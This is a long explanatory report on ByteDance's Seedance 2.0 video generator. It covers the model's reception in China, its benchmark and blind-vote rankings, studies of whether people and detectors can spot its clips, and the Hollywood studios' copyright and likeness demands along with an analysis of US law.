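Chinese filmmakers and video creators were also uneasy, but more of them were already using the tool. Pan predicted that an "AI tsunami" would sweep away traditional film and television production. The producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong* called Seedance 2.0 the strongest video generation model available. Tang, who makes AI videos professionally and works closely with Jimeng, told Sixth Tone that a one-minute video now took her about half a day instead of three or four days. She still called the model a "double-edged sword", because the technical skill that had set her apart now counted for less.

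People in China also complained about the use of likenesses. After AI-generated fight scenes depicting the Hong Kong actor Stephen Chow circulated online, his agent publicly asked whether they were an infringement.

The director Jia Zhangke, known for *Ash Is Purest White*, used Seedance 2.0 to make a short film for the Chinese New Year, *Jia Zhangke's Dance*. In it he talks with his AI double, and the model generated both of them. Jia wrote that he was not worried about technology "replacing" film, since the camera had once been an unsettling invention too. In TechRadar's *The internet says Hollywood is cooked* (2026), the critic Carrie Marshall found some of the dialogue stilted and noticed the unreal sheen of AI video, but she much preferred the short to the Cruise–Pitt fight because the film had an idea behind it.

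Jia was not a neutral judge, because he made the short with ByteDance's Doubao, according to Dao Insights' *Doubao and Jia Zhangke test AI filmmaking with Seedance 2.0 short film*. He had also joined eight other directors in a 2024 AI film project for Kuaishou's Kling (TechNode, 2024). Unlike Cruise and Pitt, he had agreed to the use of his face.

Chinese state media treated the launch as a national success. Beijing Daily promoted the Weibo hashtag "from DeepSeek to Seedance, China's AI has succeeded". DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose R1 language model startled American technology companies and investors in early 2025. The Global Times editorial, reprinted in Shanghai Information Office's *Seedance 2.0 showcases both the ‘fertile ground’ and the ‘highlight moments’* (2026), argued that DeepSeek had proved AI training could be cheap and that Seedance now proved Chinese AI could make money.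 It credited government planning and China's large supply of data, and wrote of a "wave of admiration" in Silicon Valley. Elon Musk had replied "It's happening fast" to a post praising the model.

The comparison holds for the surprise both models caused abroad, but less well for the openness the editorial also praised. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published an account of how it trained the model, whereas ByteDance kept Seedance 2.0 on its own servers and did not disclose its training data.

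## How good the clips are

Viral clips leave out the failures, so judging how close Seedance 2.0 comes to Hollywood quality requires running many prompts and counting how many fail. ByteDance did this in a large test of its own. Members of the public compared the model with its rivals in blind votes, and academic researchers measured how often viewers mistook its clips for real footage. None of them compared the clips with scenes from finished films, so their results are only indirect evidence of how the model compares with Hollywood.

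### ByteDance's own test

ByteDance designed its test, SeedVideoBench 2.0, with experts from the media industry and published the results in its technical report, *Seedance 2.0*. Software measured the more objective qualities, such as stability of motion. People ByteDance brought in from advertising and game production judged the subjective ones, such as lighting and storytelling, without knowing which model had made each clip.

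Most scores run from 1 to 5. ByteDance counts a clip as usable if it scores at least 3 and as satisfying if it scores at least 4. In text-to-video, it compared Seedance 2.0 with its own Seedance 1.5 Pro, Kuaishou's Kling 2.6 and Kling 3.0, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1. These are the average scores, leaving out Kling 2.6:

| Quality | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 1.5 Pro | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 |
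|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 2.39 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.73 |
| Following the prompt (picture) | 3.43 | 2.59 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.19 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| Audio quality | 3.63 | 2.88 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| Match between sound and picture | 3.75 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.65 | 2.54 |
| Following the prompt (sound) | 3.56 | 2.69 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.24 |

Seedance 2.0 came first on all six measures. It improved most in motion, where Seedance 1.5 Pro had been the worst model in the test. Its lead was smallest in aesthetics, at 0.31 points over Kling 3.0.

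A model can have a good average score and still produce many bad clips, so the share of clips at each level is more useful to someone who wants to make a film. The last column gives the highest share of satisfying clips that any other model achieved.

| Quality | 3 or more | 4 or more | Top mark of 5 | Best other model, 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.6% | 67.2% | 10.4% | 28.2% (Kling 3.0) |
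| Following the prompt (picture) | 85.0% | 51.2% | 8.3% | 22.5% (Sora 2 Pro) |
| Aesthetics | 96.3% | 61.7% | 9.2% | 43.6% (Kling 3.0) |
| Audio quality | 93.8% | 62.1% | 6.7% | 9.8% (Sora 2 Pro) |
| Match between sound and picture | 93.3% | 68.3% | 13.8% | 25.5% (Seedance 1.5 Pro) |
| Following the prompt (sound) | 83.9% | 57.9% | 26.9% | 31.8% (Sora 2 Pro) |

Almost every clip moved acceptably, but about one in seven followed the visual part of the prompt too poorly to be usable. A film-maker also needs a shot to be good in several ways at once. Only 51% of the clips scored 4 or more on following the visual part of the prompt, so at most 51% can have done so on all three visual qualities. If the three qualities were unrelated, the share would be about 21%. A professional would therefore probably need several attempts for many shots. Few clips scored 5 on any quality except following the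 prompt for sound.

ByteDance did not say how many clips it tested, but its percentages for Seedance 2.0 and Kling fit 326 video ratings and 224 audio ratings per model. For example, 97.55% is 318 out of 326. These counts are inferred, and two of Seedance 2.0's audio percentages, 57.94% and 26.92%, don't fit 224, so the table may contain errors. The percentages for Sora 2 Pro fit 315 video and 214 audio ratings, and those for Veo 3.1 fit 289 and 195. Those two models may have refused some prompts or failed to return a clip, in which case ByteDance did not score all the models on quite the same set of prompts.

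Each model received about 326 ratings. If the ratings were independent, chance would rarely change the gap between two models' averages by more than about 0.1 points, so Seedance 2.0's 0.65-point lead in motion is much too large to be luck. Scores for narrower categories are less reliable. Seedance 2.0's highest motion score, 4.43 for prompts that assign different features to several subjects, is consistent with an average of just seven ratings.

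### Starting from pictures and reference files

The model did somewhat worse when animating a user's picture. Its motion score averaged 3.35 in image-to-video and 3.75 in text-to-video, though the two tests used different prompts. It still led every overall category. Kling 3.0 came closest in preserving the original picture, scoring 3.18 to Seedance's 3.31.

Scores were lower when Seedance 2.0 worked from reference files. Raters gave it 3.03 out of 5 for how closely its videos matched the files overall, 2.64 for copying a movement and 2.37 for copying a style. No rival reached 2.0 for copying either movement or style. Someone who uploads a dance clip can expect a closer copy from Seedance 2.0 than from the other models in the test, but often not a faithful one.

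Seedance 2.0 did better at editing existing videos. Kling O1, another Kuaishou model, was slightly better at making the requested edit, scoring 2.29 against 2.20 on a scale of 1 to 3. But Seedance 2.0 was much better at preserving the rest of the video, scoring 3.75 out of 5 against 3.09 for the best rival, Kling 3 Omni.

### Weak spots

Seedance 2.0 did worst at extending clips. It scored 1.93 out of 3 for doing what the user asked, compared with 2.78 for Google's Veo 3.1, and earned full marks on 32% of the extensions, compared with 89% for Veo. The comparison favours Veo, which can only extend videos it generated itself, while Seedance 2.0 accepts any video. Still, the weakness matters for longer films, because a user who wants a scene longer than 15 seconds has to extend a clip or join separate ones.

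Seedance 2.0 scored 2.71 out of 5 for keeping the first frame unchanged while copying a movement, compared with 4.31 for Kling 3 Omni. Kling may be the better choice, despite its weaker motion, for an advertiser whose product must match its photograph exactly.

When users supplied both a picture of a character and a voice recording, the model scored 2.29 out of 3 for following the task and 2.37 out of 5 for matching the files. ByteDance acknowledged that this is still difficult.

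Scenes with several people caused other problems. ByteDance listed lip-sync errors with multiple speakers among the remaining faults, although the model scored a respectable 3.86 for matching sound and picture in Chinese conversations. It scored lower on groups in image-to-video, averaging 3.00 for their motion and 2.88 for following prompts about them. In text-to-video, it led outright in 29 of 30 motion categories and tied with Kling 3.0 in the other, coordinated group motion.

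Physics remained difficult too. In image-to-video, Seedance 2.0 averaged 2.87 for motion in a category on everyday physical reactions, just below the level ByteDance counts as usable. Kling 3.0 scored 2.73. In the equivalent text-to-video category, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.46, up from 1.69 for its predecessor, Seedance 1.5 Pro.

### How far to trust the scores

ByteDance chose the prompts, the raters, the rival models and the rules for scoring. It also used evaluation results while developing the model, so Seedance 2.0 may be better suited to this test than to ordinary users' prompts. The technical report does not give the number of raters or how often they agreed. It also shows at least one sign of carelessness, giving Kling 2.6 an average of 0.56 for following prompts about animal sounds on a scale that is supposed to start at 1.

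The choice of prompts could affect the results for sound in particular, because four of the 17 audio categories cover Chinese dialects, conversation, variety shows and opera. Veo 3.1 scored 1.20 and Sora 2 Pro 1.86 for following prompts in a dialect, which lowered their averages but would not matter to a Brazilian or American user. Seedance 2.0's lead in sound doesn't depend entirely on Chinese, though. It also led in English, scoring 4.17 for audio quality against 3.17 for Kling 3.0, the next best.

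A developer's test is most useful for comparing a model with its predecessor and for finding faults, since a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product. It is less reliable for ranking competitors. ByteDance used a comparison with real footage to tune the model. The result of that comparison would be the most relevant to the question about Hollywood, but the company did not publish it.

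### Blind votes on Arena

Arena, a website created by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, lets the public compare AI models. For video, it shows a user two clips from anonymous models, and the user votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a rating for each model.

ByteDance reproduced Arena's rankings of 8 April 2026 in its technical report. Seedance 2.0 came first in text-to-video with 1,450 points, 79 ahead of Veo 3.1. It also led image-to-video with 1,449, 29 ahead of Grok Imagine Video from Elon Musk's xAI. Arena marked both ratings as preliminary because they came from only 2,702 and 6,998 votes.

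The ratings work like those in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, the difference between two ratings gives the share of votes that one model should win against the other:

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

- $E_A$ is the expected share of votes for model A, ignoring ties.
- $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of models A and B.

For a lead of 79 points, the power of ten is about 0.63, so model A should win 1/1.63 of the votes, or 61%. A lead of 29 points gives 54%. The margins of error in text-to-video were 15 points for Seedance 2.0 and 16 for Veo 3.1, so the true figure behind the 61% could plausibly be between 58% and 64%.

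Voters therefore clearly favoured Seedance 2.0 in text-to-video, but they would still have preferred Veo 3.1 about four times in ten. ByteDance's own test suggests a much wider gap. If someone picked a random clip from each model in that test, Seedance's would have the higher mark for motion about 73% of the time and the same mark another 23%. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since ByteDance included many difficult ones. Arena's voters also judge the whole clip, so they may choose one for its colours or subject even if the other has better motion.

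Arena's results are stronger evidence of what ordinary users like than of professional quality. ByteDance pointed out that its model won at 720p against rivals at 1080p, and took this to mean that viewers care more about motion and coherence than resolution. That is plausible for two clips side by side on a laptop, but the lower resolution would be much easier to see in a cinema.

Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 soon became a close competitor to Seedance 2.0. Later in the spring, Seedance led HappyHorse on Arena by 1,460 to 1,444 in text-to-video and by 1,454 to 1,444 in image-to-video, according to The Batch's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. By 12 May, with more than 22,000 votes for ByteDance's model, its text-to-video lead over Alibaba's was 22 points (Arena, 2026), which corresponds to winning 53% of the votes between the two.

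The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs similar blind comparisons and found Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 even closer. HappyHorse-1.0 led three of the firm's four video categories in the spring. Around the middle of the year, both models had 1,211 points on its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Kling 3.0 Omni was third with 1,099, so either leader would be expected to beat it in about 66% of votes. This supports ByteDance's finding that Seedance 2.0 was well ahead of Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1, but ByteDance's test did not include HappyHorse-1.0, Seedance's strongest rival, which came out only in April.

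### Whether viewers can spot the clips

The most direct independent evidence on realism comes from a test of fake news footage. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, public emergencies and other newsworthy events. They gave nine video generators the first frame of each clip and a description of what happened, and had each one generate a continuation. Some companies' filters rejected some requests. The final set had about 16,000 generated clips, with the sound removed.

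Twenty reviewers then watched real and generated clips in random order and labelled each one "real", "generated" or "uncertain". Three reviewers judged each clip in the main analysis.

| Source of the clip | Judged real | Uncertain | Judged generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 71.9% | 5.3% | 22.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.9% | 7.4% | 40.7% |
| Kling | 47.7% | 7.3% | 45.1% |
| HappyHorse | 37.2% | 6.9% | 55.9% |
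| Runway | 34.8% | 5.6% | 59.7% |
| Hailuo | 31.8% | 5.3% | 63.0% |
| Average of four open-source models | 26.3% | 5.0% | 68.6% |

Of the nine generators, Seedance 2.0 fooled reviewers most often. They took its clips for real more than half the time, and leaving out any one reviewer did not change the ranking. The researchers also found 633 generated clips that five reviewers in a row had judged real, including 159 from Seedance 2.0 and 160 from Kling.

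The reviewers could still tell the two apart to some extent. They labeled Seedance clips "generated" almost twice as often as they did real footage. If there were equal numbers of each and "uncertain" counted as a mistake, they would have been right about 56% of the time.

The researchers chose conditions that help a generator, so these results don't mean that half of Seedance 2.0's clips look like Hollywood films. Each clip started from a real photograph, ran for about 2 to 8 seconds and had no sound, so nobody could notice an odd voice or bad lip-syncing. News and amateur footage is also often shaky and blurred, which can hide faults. Viewers look more closely at a film scene's actors, lighting and camera work. Clips that pass as news footage meet a lower artistic standard, but they matter more for misinformation.

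Clips from other generators had also become hard to spot by then. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1 but not Seedance 2.0, using silent five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera or an interviewer. Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones. Viewers had caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two recent collections of older-style deepfakes.

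### Whether software can

Detection software did worse than the reviewers on Seedance 2.0. Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors, which score each video on how likely it is to be fake, and measured how often a detector scored a generated clip higher than a real one. Guessing would give 50%. The seven averaged 47.5% on Seedance 2.0, so they gave the real clip the higher score slightly more often. All seven had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public tests.

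General-purpose AI models were little better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of those the researchers tested, but when asked to label clips "real" or "generated", it was right only 54.3% of the time on Seedance 2.0, with real and generated clips weighted equally. This was its lowest score for any of the nine generators, compared with 74.5% on LTX, an open-source model.

A specialised detector called Skyra seemed much more capable, and its better version scored 74.8% on Seedance 2.0. But the researchers found that Skyra relied heavily on the timestamps that accompanied the frames. They traced this to material in which clips that ended at exactly five seconds were disproportionately likely to have one label. When they replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and kept the pictures the same, Skyra's score fell to 54.5%.

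Generated clips are even harder to detect after the kinds of changes that reposting on social media can cause. When the researchers recompressed clips, shrank them, lowered the frame rate and added a fake news badge, the share of generated clips that the specialised detectors caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%, averaged over all nine generators. The badge alone made the detectors more likely to classify a clip as real. Detectors that analyse only the picture are therefore a poor defence against fake Seedance videos.

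### Reasoning in video

Seedance 2.0 had no advantage over Veo 3.1 in at least one test that went beyond appearance. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) tests "thinking with video", the ability to reason about a problem and show the solution in a clip. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.52 overall and Veo 3.1 scored 3.55, a negligible difference. Voters on Arena clearly preferred Seedance's videos to Veo's, so the model that makes more attractive videos doesn't necessarily reason better.

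Scores like these also depend on any program that rewrites the prompt before the video generator receives it. The same researchers trained such a program. An open model called Wan 2.2 scored 44.48 on another reasoning test with the fully trained rewriter, and 40.26 when they trained the rewriter without its three main rewards. If Seedance 2.0 has a prompt rewriter, as 1.0 did, some of its successes and mistakes may come from the rewriter.

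### The ranking in late 2026

Seedance 2.0 remained at or near the top until the summer. In about August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* still had it first with 1,191 points, but the Chinese company MiniMax's H3 had 1,184 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash had 1,182. New models then overtook it. These were the ratings of some leading models on Arena on 1 December:

| Model | Company | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
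|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | 1,541 | 1,510 |
| Kling 4.0 | Kuaishou | 1,505 | 1,498 |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 1,487 | 1,495 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | xAI | 1,487 | 1,453 |
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1,480 | 1,479 |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 1,476 | 1,483 |
| H3 | MiniMax | 1,456 | 1,495 |

Seedance 2.0 was seventh in both rankings, partly because two earlier versions of Gemini Omni also beat it in text-to-video. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash should win about 59% of text-to-video votes against Seedance, close to the advantage Seedance had over Veo 3.1 in April. Google's lead in image-to-video was much smaller, at 31 points, or an expected 54% of votes.

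Seedance 2.0 had more points in December than when it was in first place. Several companies had since built better models, but Seedance 2.0 itself had not become worse. Ratings are relative, so a model's rating can change as voters compare it with new opponents. Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1, Seedance 2.0's main American rivals at launch, had stayed at about 1,365.

Voters only slightly preferred ByteDance's successor, Seedance 2.5, which was 7 points ahead of 2.0 in text-to-video and 16 ahead in image-to-video, equivalent to winning 51% and 52% of votes. This probably understates the improvement for people who make longer films, because comparing two videos made from one prompt or picture does little to test the new model's longer clips and finer editing.

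Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, an autumn ranking based only on votes from the firm's own evaluators, shows how close the leading models had become. In image-to-video with sound, H3 was first with 1,140 points, Seedance 2.5 was third with 1,138 and Seedance 2.0 was seventh with 1,121. The margins of error were 15 to 18 points, so the order of the top seven could easily change. Kling 4.0 was not in the ranking, and Kling 3.0 was far behind with 1,000.

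People can download MiniMax's H3 and run it on their own hardware, which they can't do with the Seedance models. In December, H3 had the same image-to-video rating on Arena as Seedance 2.5. By then, people could animate a photograph at roughly Seedance's level without going through ByteDance or accepting the limits it placed on its apps.

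## The Hollywood studios' legal demands

The MPA responded on 12 February 2026, the day Seedance 2.0 officially launched in China. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale" in a single day, and of launching the service without meaningful safeguards. *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement* (Mann, 2026) printed the full statement, which named no films. Over the next eight days, the studios and then the MPA sent letters with specific examples and demands.

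### The letters

Disney was the first to write to ByteDance, on 13 February. Its outside lawyer, David Singer, alleged that ByteDance had supplied Seedance with "a pirated library of Disney's copyrighted characters", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Singer said ByteDance was reproducing and distributing the characters and creating derivative works from them, all of which American law reserves for the copyright owner. He attached examples that users had posted on social media.

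Such letters had worked for Disney before. The chatbot company Character.AI changed how it used Disney's characters after receiving one in September 2025, and Google reportedly took down dozens of AI videos after receiving another in December. Disney had also agreed to license characters to OpenAI for the Sora video service and to invest $1 billion in the company.

Paramount Skydance then wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. It complained about both Seedance and the image generator Seedream, and called it "self-evident" that ByteDance had trained the models on Paramount's works, according to TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models*. Sony Pictures demanded that ByteDance immediately remove Sony's works from the training data, according to No Film School's *Sony Joins Revolt Against Seedance 2.0 Over AI Copyright Infringement*.

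Warner Bros. Discovery and Netflix wrote to ByteDance on 17 February. Warner addressed its letter to John Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel, who had held the same job at Warner. Wayne Smith, a senior Warner lawyer, told him that ByteDance was infringing "the very same properties you spent many years protecting". Smith argued that users were not the root cause of the infringement, because Seedance came "pre-loaded" with Warner's characters. He also asked why ByteDance had not added safeguards before the release if it could add them so quickly afterwards. But he took ByteDance's promise of safeguards as a sign that the companies might settle the matter themselves, according to TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’*.

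Netflix was the first studio to threaten "immediate litigation". It told ByteDance to stop generating material from its shows, remove infringing clips, identify all the infringements and revoke third parties' access. It also alleged that ByteDance itself had promoted *Bridgerton*-style clips, using #Bridgerton tags on official accounts such as BytePlus's. The allegation, reported in TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*, could matter in court because it concerns ByteDance's own conduct, not only its users'.

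| Studio | Date of letter | Works and characters named |
|---|---|---|
| Disney | 13 February | Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu, Peter Griffin from *Family Guy* |
| Paramount Skydance | By 16 February | *The Godfather*, *Star Trek*, *South Park*, *Dora the Explorer*, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* |
| Warner Bros. Discovery | 17 February | Superman, Batman, *Game of Thrones* |
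| Netflix | 17 February | *Stranger Things*, *KPop Demon Hunters*, *Squid Game*, *Bridgerton* |

The press reported these examples, but the letters may have named more. Users had also made clips from *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*, according to The Decoder's *Warner Bros. says Bytedance deliberately trained Seedance on its characters*.

### ByteDance's reply and the MPA's letter

ByteDance replied on 15 February in a short statement that many outlets carried the next day. The company said it respected intellectual property rights and was strengthening its safeguards to prevent "the unauthorized use of intellectual property and likeness by users". It did not mention training, and it blamed users for the unauthorized use.

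The MPA rejected this account in its letter of 20 February. It wrote that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works without consent, released it without guardrails, and reproduced and distributed infringing content. The MPA called infringement a "feature, not a bug" of the service, according to Davies in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*. It wanted "far more than general statements" by 27 February. It described the letter as a "collective industry response", according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026).

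### The actors' union and the senators

In a statement on 13 February, SAG-AFTRA supported the studios on copyright but also objected to the unauthorised use of its members' voices and faces, which it said "undercuts the ability of human talent to earn a livelihood". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos* illustrates the statement with an AI-generated Elijah Wood as Frodo.

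Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, made the broadest demand, telling ByteDance in a letter dated 16 March to shut down Seedance 2.0 and remove unlicensed works from its data (Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). They called the company's promise of better safeguards a "delay tactic". Their most striking example was a near-exact copy of a shot from the film *F1*, which a user claimed to have made for nine cents.

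In their letter, the senators dated the Cruise–Pitt clip to the first 24 hours after the launch on 12 February, but Robinson had posted it earlier. They also accused ByteDance of "introducing Seedance 2.0 into American markets", but CapCut didn't offer the model in the United States until three weeks later. They asserted that ByteDance had made no effort to license training material, which outsiders could not know. Two senators can't order a company to close a product, so the letter mainly added political pressure.

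Welch and Blackburn have also backed the TRAIN Act, a bill that would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether an AI developer trained on their works. Finding this out was the main obstacle the studios faced with ByteDance.

### Training on films

Copying a film to train a model is normally infringement in the United States unless the owner agrees or an exception applies. A studio would first have to prove the copying. ByteDance would then probably argue fair use, for which courts weigh four factors:

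- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds a new purpose or character
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the defendant used
- the effect on the market for the original, or on its value

ByteDance's best argument is that the model learns general patterns from videos, such as how people move, to make new ones. It could cite two California rulings from June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors showed too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

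Neither ruling fits Seedance very well. The studios have Seedance clips of Darth Vader and Superman to show a judge, whereas the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that the AI gave users infringing copies of their books. Alsup noted that such copies would have made *Bartz* a different case.

Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argued against fair use in a brief supporting the plaintiffs suing OpenAI. It argued that AI training has no transformative purpose, that a market for training licences already exists, and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against a developer. It also argued that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* undermined the earlier rulings on which AI companies rely. In that case, the court found that licensing Warhol's portrait of Prince to a magazine served much the same purpose as the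 photograph Warhol had worked from. This argument seems stronger against a video generator than against many other AI products, because people can watch its clips for entertainment, as they do films.

Disney's deal with OpenAI is some evidence that studios can sell licences to AI companies. But permission to generate characters isn't necessarily permission to train on whole films, so the deal doesn't settle whether ByteDance's training cost Disney a sale.

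Higher courts may change the rules. In July, an appeal was still pending over a legal research tool whose developer used material from the legal database Westlaw, according to Law360's *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026).

#### What the clips prove about training

Paramount's claim that the training was "self-evident" is partly right. If a user types only "SpongeBob" and the model draws him correctly, it must have learned what he looks like. It could have learned this from trailers, posters, toys or fans' videos rather than complete episodes. The studio also owns rights in much of that material, so its legal claim might survive. But how much ByteDance copied, and whether it used pirated films, depends on the source.

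A clip made with reference inputs is weaker evidence that the model was trained on a studio's work. If the user uploaded a picture of SpongeBob, the model could have copied his appearance from it. A studio would do better to run text prompts without any files, record every attempt, and look for details that appear only in a particular scene.

ByteDance's technical report on Seedance 2.0 lists accuracy on "well-known IP references" among the model's editing strengths. In the Chinese entertainment business, "IP" often means a popular character or franchise, so the phrase is good evidence that the model could handle recognisable characters and that ByteDance saw this as an advantage. A studio could cite it to argue that the company knew what its product could do.

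The phrase does not prove that ByteDance trained on Hollywood films. In editing, the user supplies a video and often a picture, which may already show the character. ByteDance did not name the franchises, and some could be Chinese or licensed. It published the report in April, two months after the studios' letters, so the phrase is only indirect evidence of what the company knew at launch.

### Recognisable characters

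The studios' strongest claim is over characters, because they can make it without seeing the training data. They have to show that they own the copyright and that a clip copies protected expression. Federal courts in California protect a character separately from the film if it has physical as well as conceptual qualities, stays recognisable from one appearance to the next, and is especially distinctive. An appeals court set out this test in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile.

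Darth Vader and SpongeBob almost certainly qualify for copyright protection. Netflix would have more trouble with the silver gown Sophie Baek wears in *Bridgerton*, which it also mentioned in its letter. American copyright gives clothing designs only limited protection, so Netflix would need to rely on the character or the scene as a whole. The general look of a series is even harder to protect, because copyright does not cover style.

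ByteDance could argue that some clips are fair use, such as parodies that comment on the original. That argument might protect a few clips, but a straightforward fight between Thanos and Superman doesn't obviously comment on either character. A ruling on one clip also wouldn't decide the others, since courts judge fair use case by case.

American courts can award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The total depends on the number of works infringed, not the number of videos generated. Even at the maximum, damages for 100 works would come to $15 million, which ByteDance could easily afford. An order to block the characters or retrain the model would probably be a greater threat.

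### Responsibility for users' clips

ByteDance's statement and Warner's letter give different accounts of who makes a clip. Under American law, a company infringes directly if its own conduct causes the copying. ByteDance could compare itself to Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on its servers. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that the customers made those recordings, because they pressed the button to record.

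When a clip is made from text, the studios have a good answer to the argument that the user, not ByteDance, makes the copy. Cablevision's customers chose a programme and got a recording of it, whereas someone who types "Spider-Man" provides only a name, and ByteDance's model generates the costume, face and movements. ByteDance has a better case when the user uploads a film scene and asks for a copy, although its model still makes the new clip.

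A company can also be *vicariously* liable for other people's infringement if it has the right and ability to control the infringement and benefits financially from it in a direct way. ByteDance runs the model on its own servers, filters requests and charges for clips, so the studios could point to evidence of both control and financial benefit. They would still have to tie the income to the infringement. In a case against the chipmaker Nvidia over language models, the judge dismissed a vicarious claim because the authors who sued had not adequately alleged control or financial benefit, but let their direct and contributory claims proceed. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) summarises the ruling.

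*Contributory* liability applies to companies that knowingly help or encourage others to infringe. In December 2025, a judge let the publisher Ziff Davis pursue such a claim against OpenAI, partly because the publisher had plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew or should have known about users' infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). In March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed this liability for internet providers, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026). Knowledge alone may therefore no longer be enough to hold an AI company liable.

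Companies that intentionally promote infringement may still be liable. The #Bridgerton tags could therefore help Netflix if ByteDance's staff posted them and the clips copied protected parts of the show. A judge would probably give more weight to an official account advertising such clips than to users' ability to make them.

### Faces and voices

Actors would have to bring most likeness claims themselves. California's common law requires an actor to show that the defendant used their identity for its own advantage and without consent, and that this caused harm. A separate state statute covers knowing use in products or advertising. Imitating a voice can also support a claim. In 1988, a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial in which another singer imitated her.

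Tom Cruise could argue that the ability to generate videos of film stars helped ByteDance attract users, and that a realistic double competes with the performances he sells. ByteDance could reply that Robinson chose the actors and the story, and that the constitutional right to free speech protects films about real people. Olivia de Havilland lost a similar case in 2018 over a television series in which another actress played her.

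A digital double is harder for ByteDance to defend than an actress playing a real person. California courts ask whether a work transforms the person's likeness or merely reproduces it. In 2011, one ruled for the band No Doubt against the makers of a video game whose realistic avatars showed the band's members doing what had made them famous. A clip of Cruise in a film-style fight seems closer to those avatars than to an actress's portrayal of de Havilland. But the claim against Robinson, who made the clip, is more straightforward than one against ByteDance, which supplied the tool.

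### American law and a Chinese service

American copyright law generally doesn't cover copying that takes place entirely abroad, but it does cover infringement in the United States by a foreign company. No Film School oversimplified this when it doubted that the studios' demands would have much effect, reasoning that ByteDance is based in China and does not have to follow American law.

The training claim is the most vulnerable to this problem. If ByteDance downloaded the films and trained the model on servers in China, a U.S. court could find that the copying happened outside its reach. The studios would need evidence that some of the copying took place in the United States, and ByteDance has not disclosed where it trained the model.

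US copyright law may apply to clips sent from abroad to American viewers. In 2018, a federal appeals court in Washington held a Polish broadcaster liable for streaming programmes from Poland to the United States, because viewers saw them there. A studio could make a similar argument about clips that ByteDance's servers send to American users.

When the studios wrote in February, Seedance 2.0 was officially available only in China. Many of the clips Americans saw had reached them through social media posts, so ByteDance could say that it had not sent them to the United States. That argument weakened on 7 April, when CapCut began offering the model to Americans.

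A studio would also need a court with authority over ByteDance and a way to collect any damages. The company has an American subsidiary, ByteDance Inc., and sells apps to American customers, so it can't ignore a judgment as easily as a company with no business in the United States.

### Has anyone sued over Seedance?

No studio had sued by 19 February, according to Piracy Monitor's *ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 AI video generator is a ‘high-speed piracy engine’* (2026). The European Union's IP Helpdesk, which advises businesses, also knew of no notable lawsuit over the model when it published *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026) in early March. No studio appears to have sued before the MPA reached its agreement with ByteDance in August.

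ByteDance faces a lawsuit over the training of its other video models, including the earlier MagicVideo. Ted Entertainment, the company behind the *H3 Podcast*, and two other YouTube creators sued in 2025, before Seedance 2.0 came out. They allege that ByteDance scraped millions of YouTube videos.

They allege that ByteDance bypassed technical barriers that YouTube uses to prevent downloading. American copyright law prohibits this separately from ordinary infringement, so they can challenge how ByteDance obtained the videos without first showing that a generated clip resembles one of theirs.

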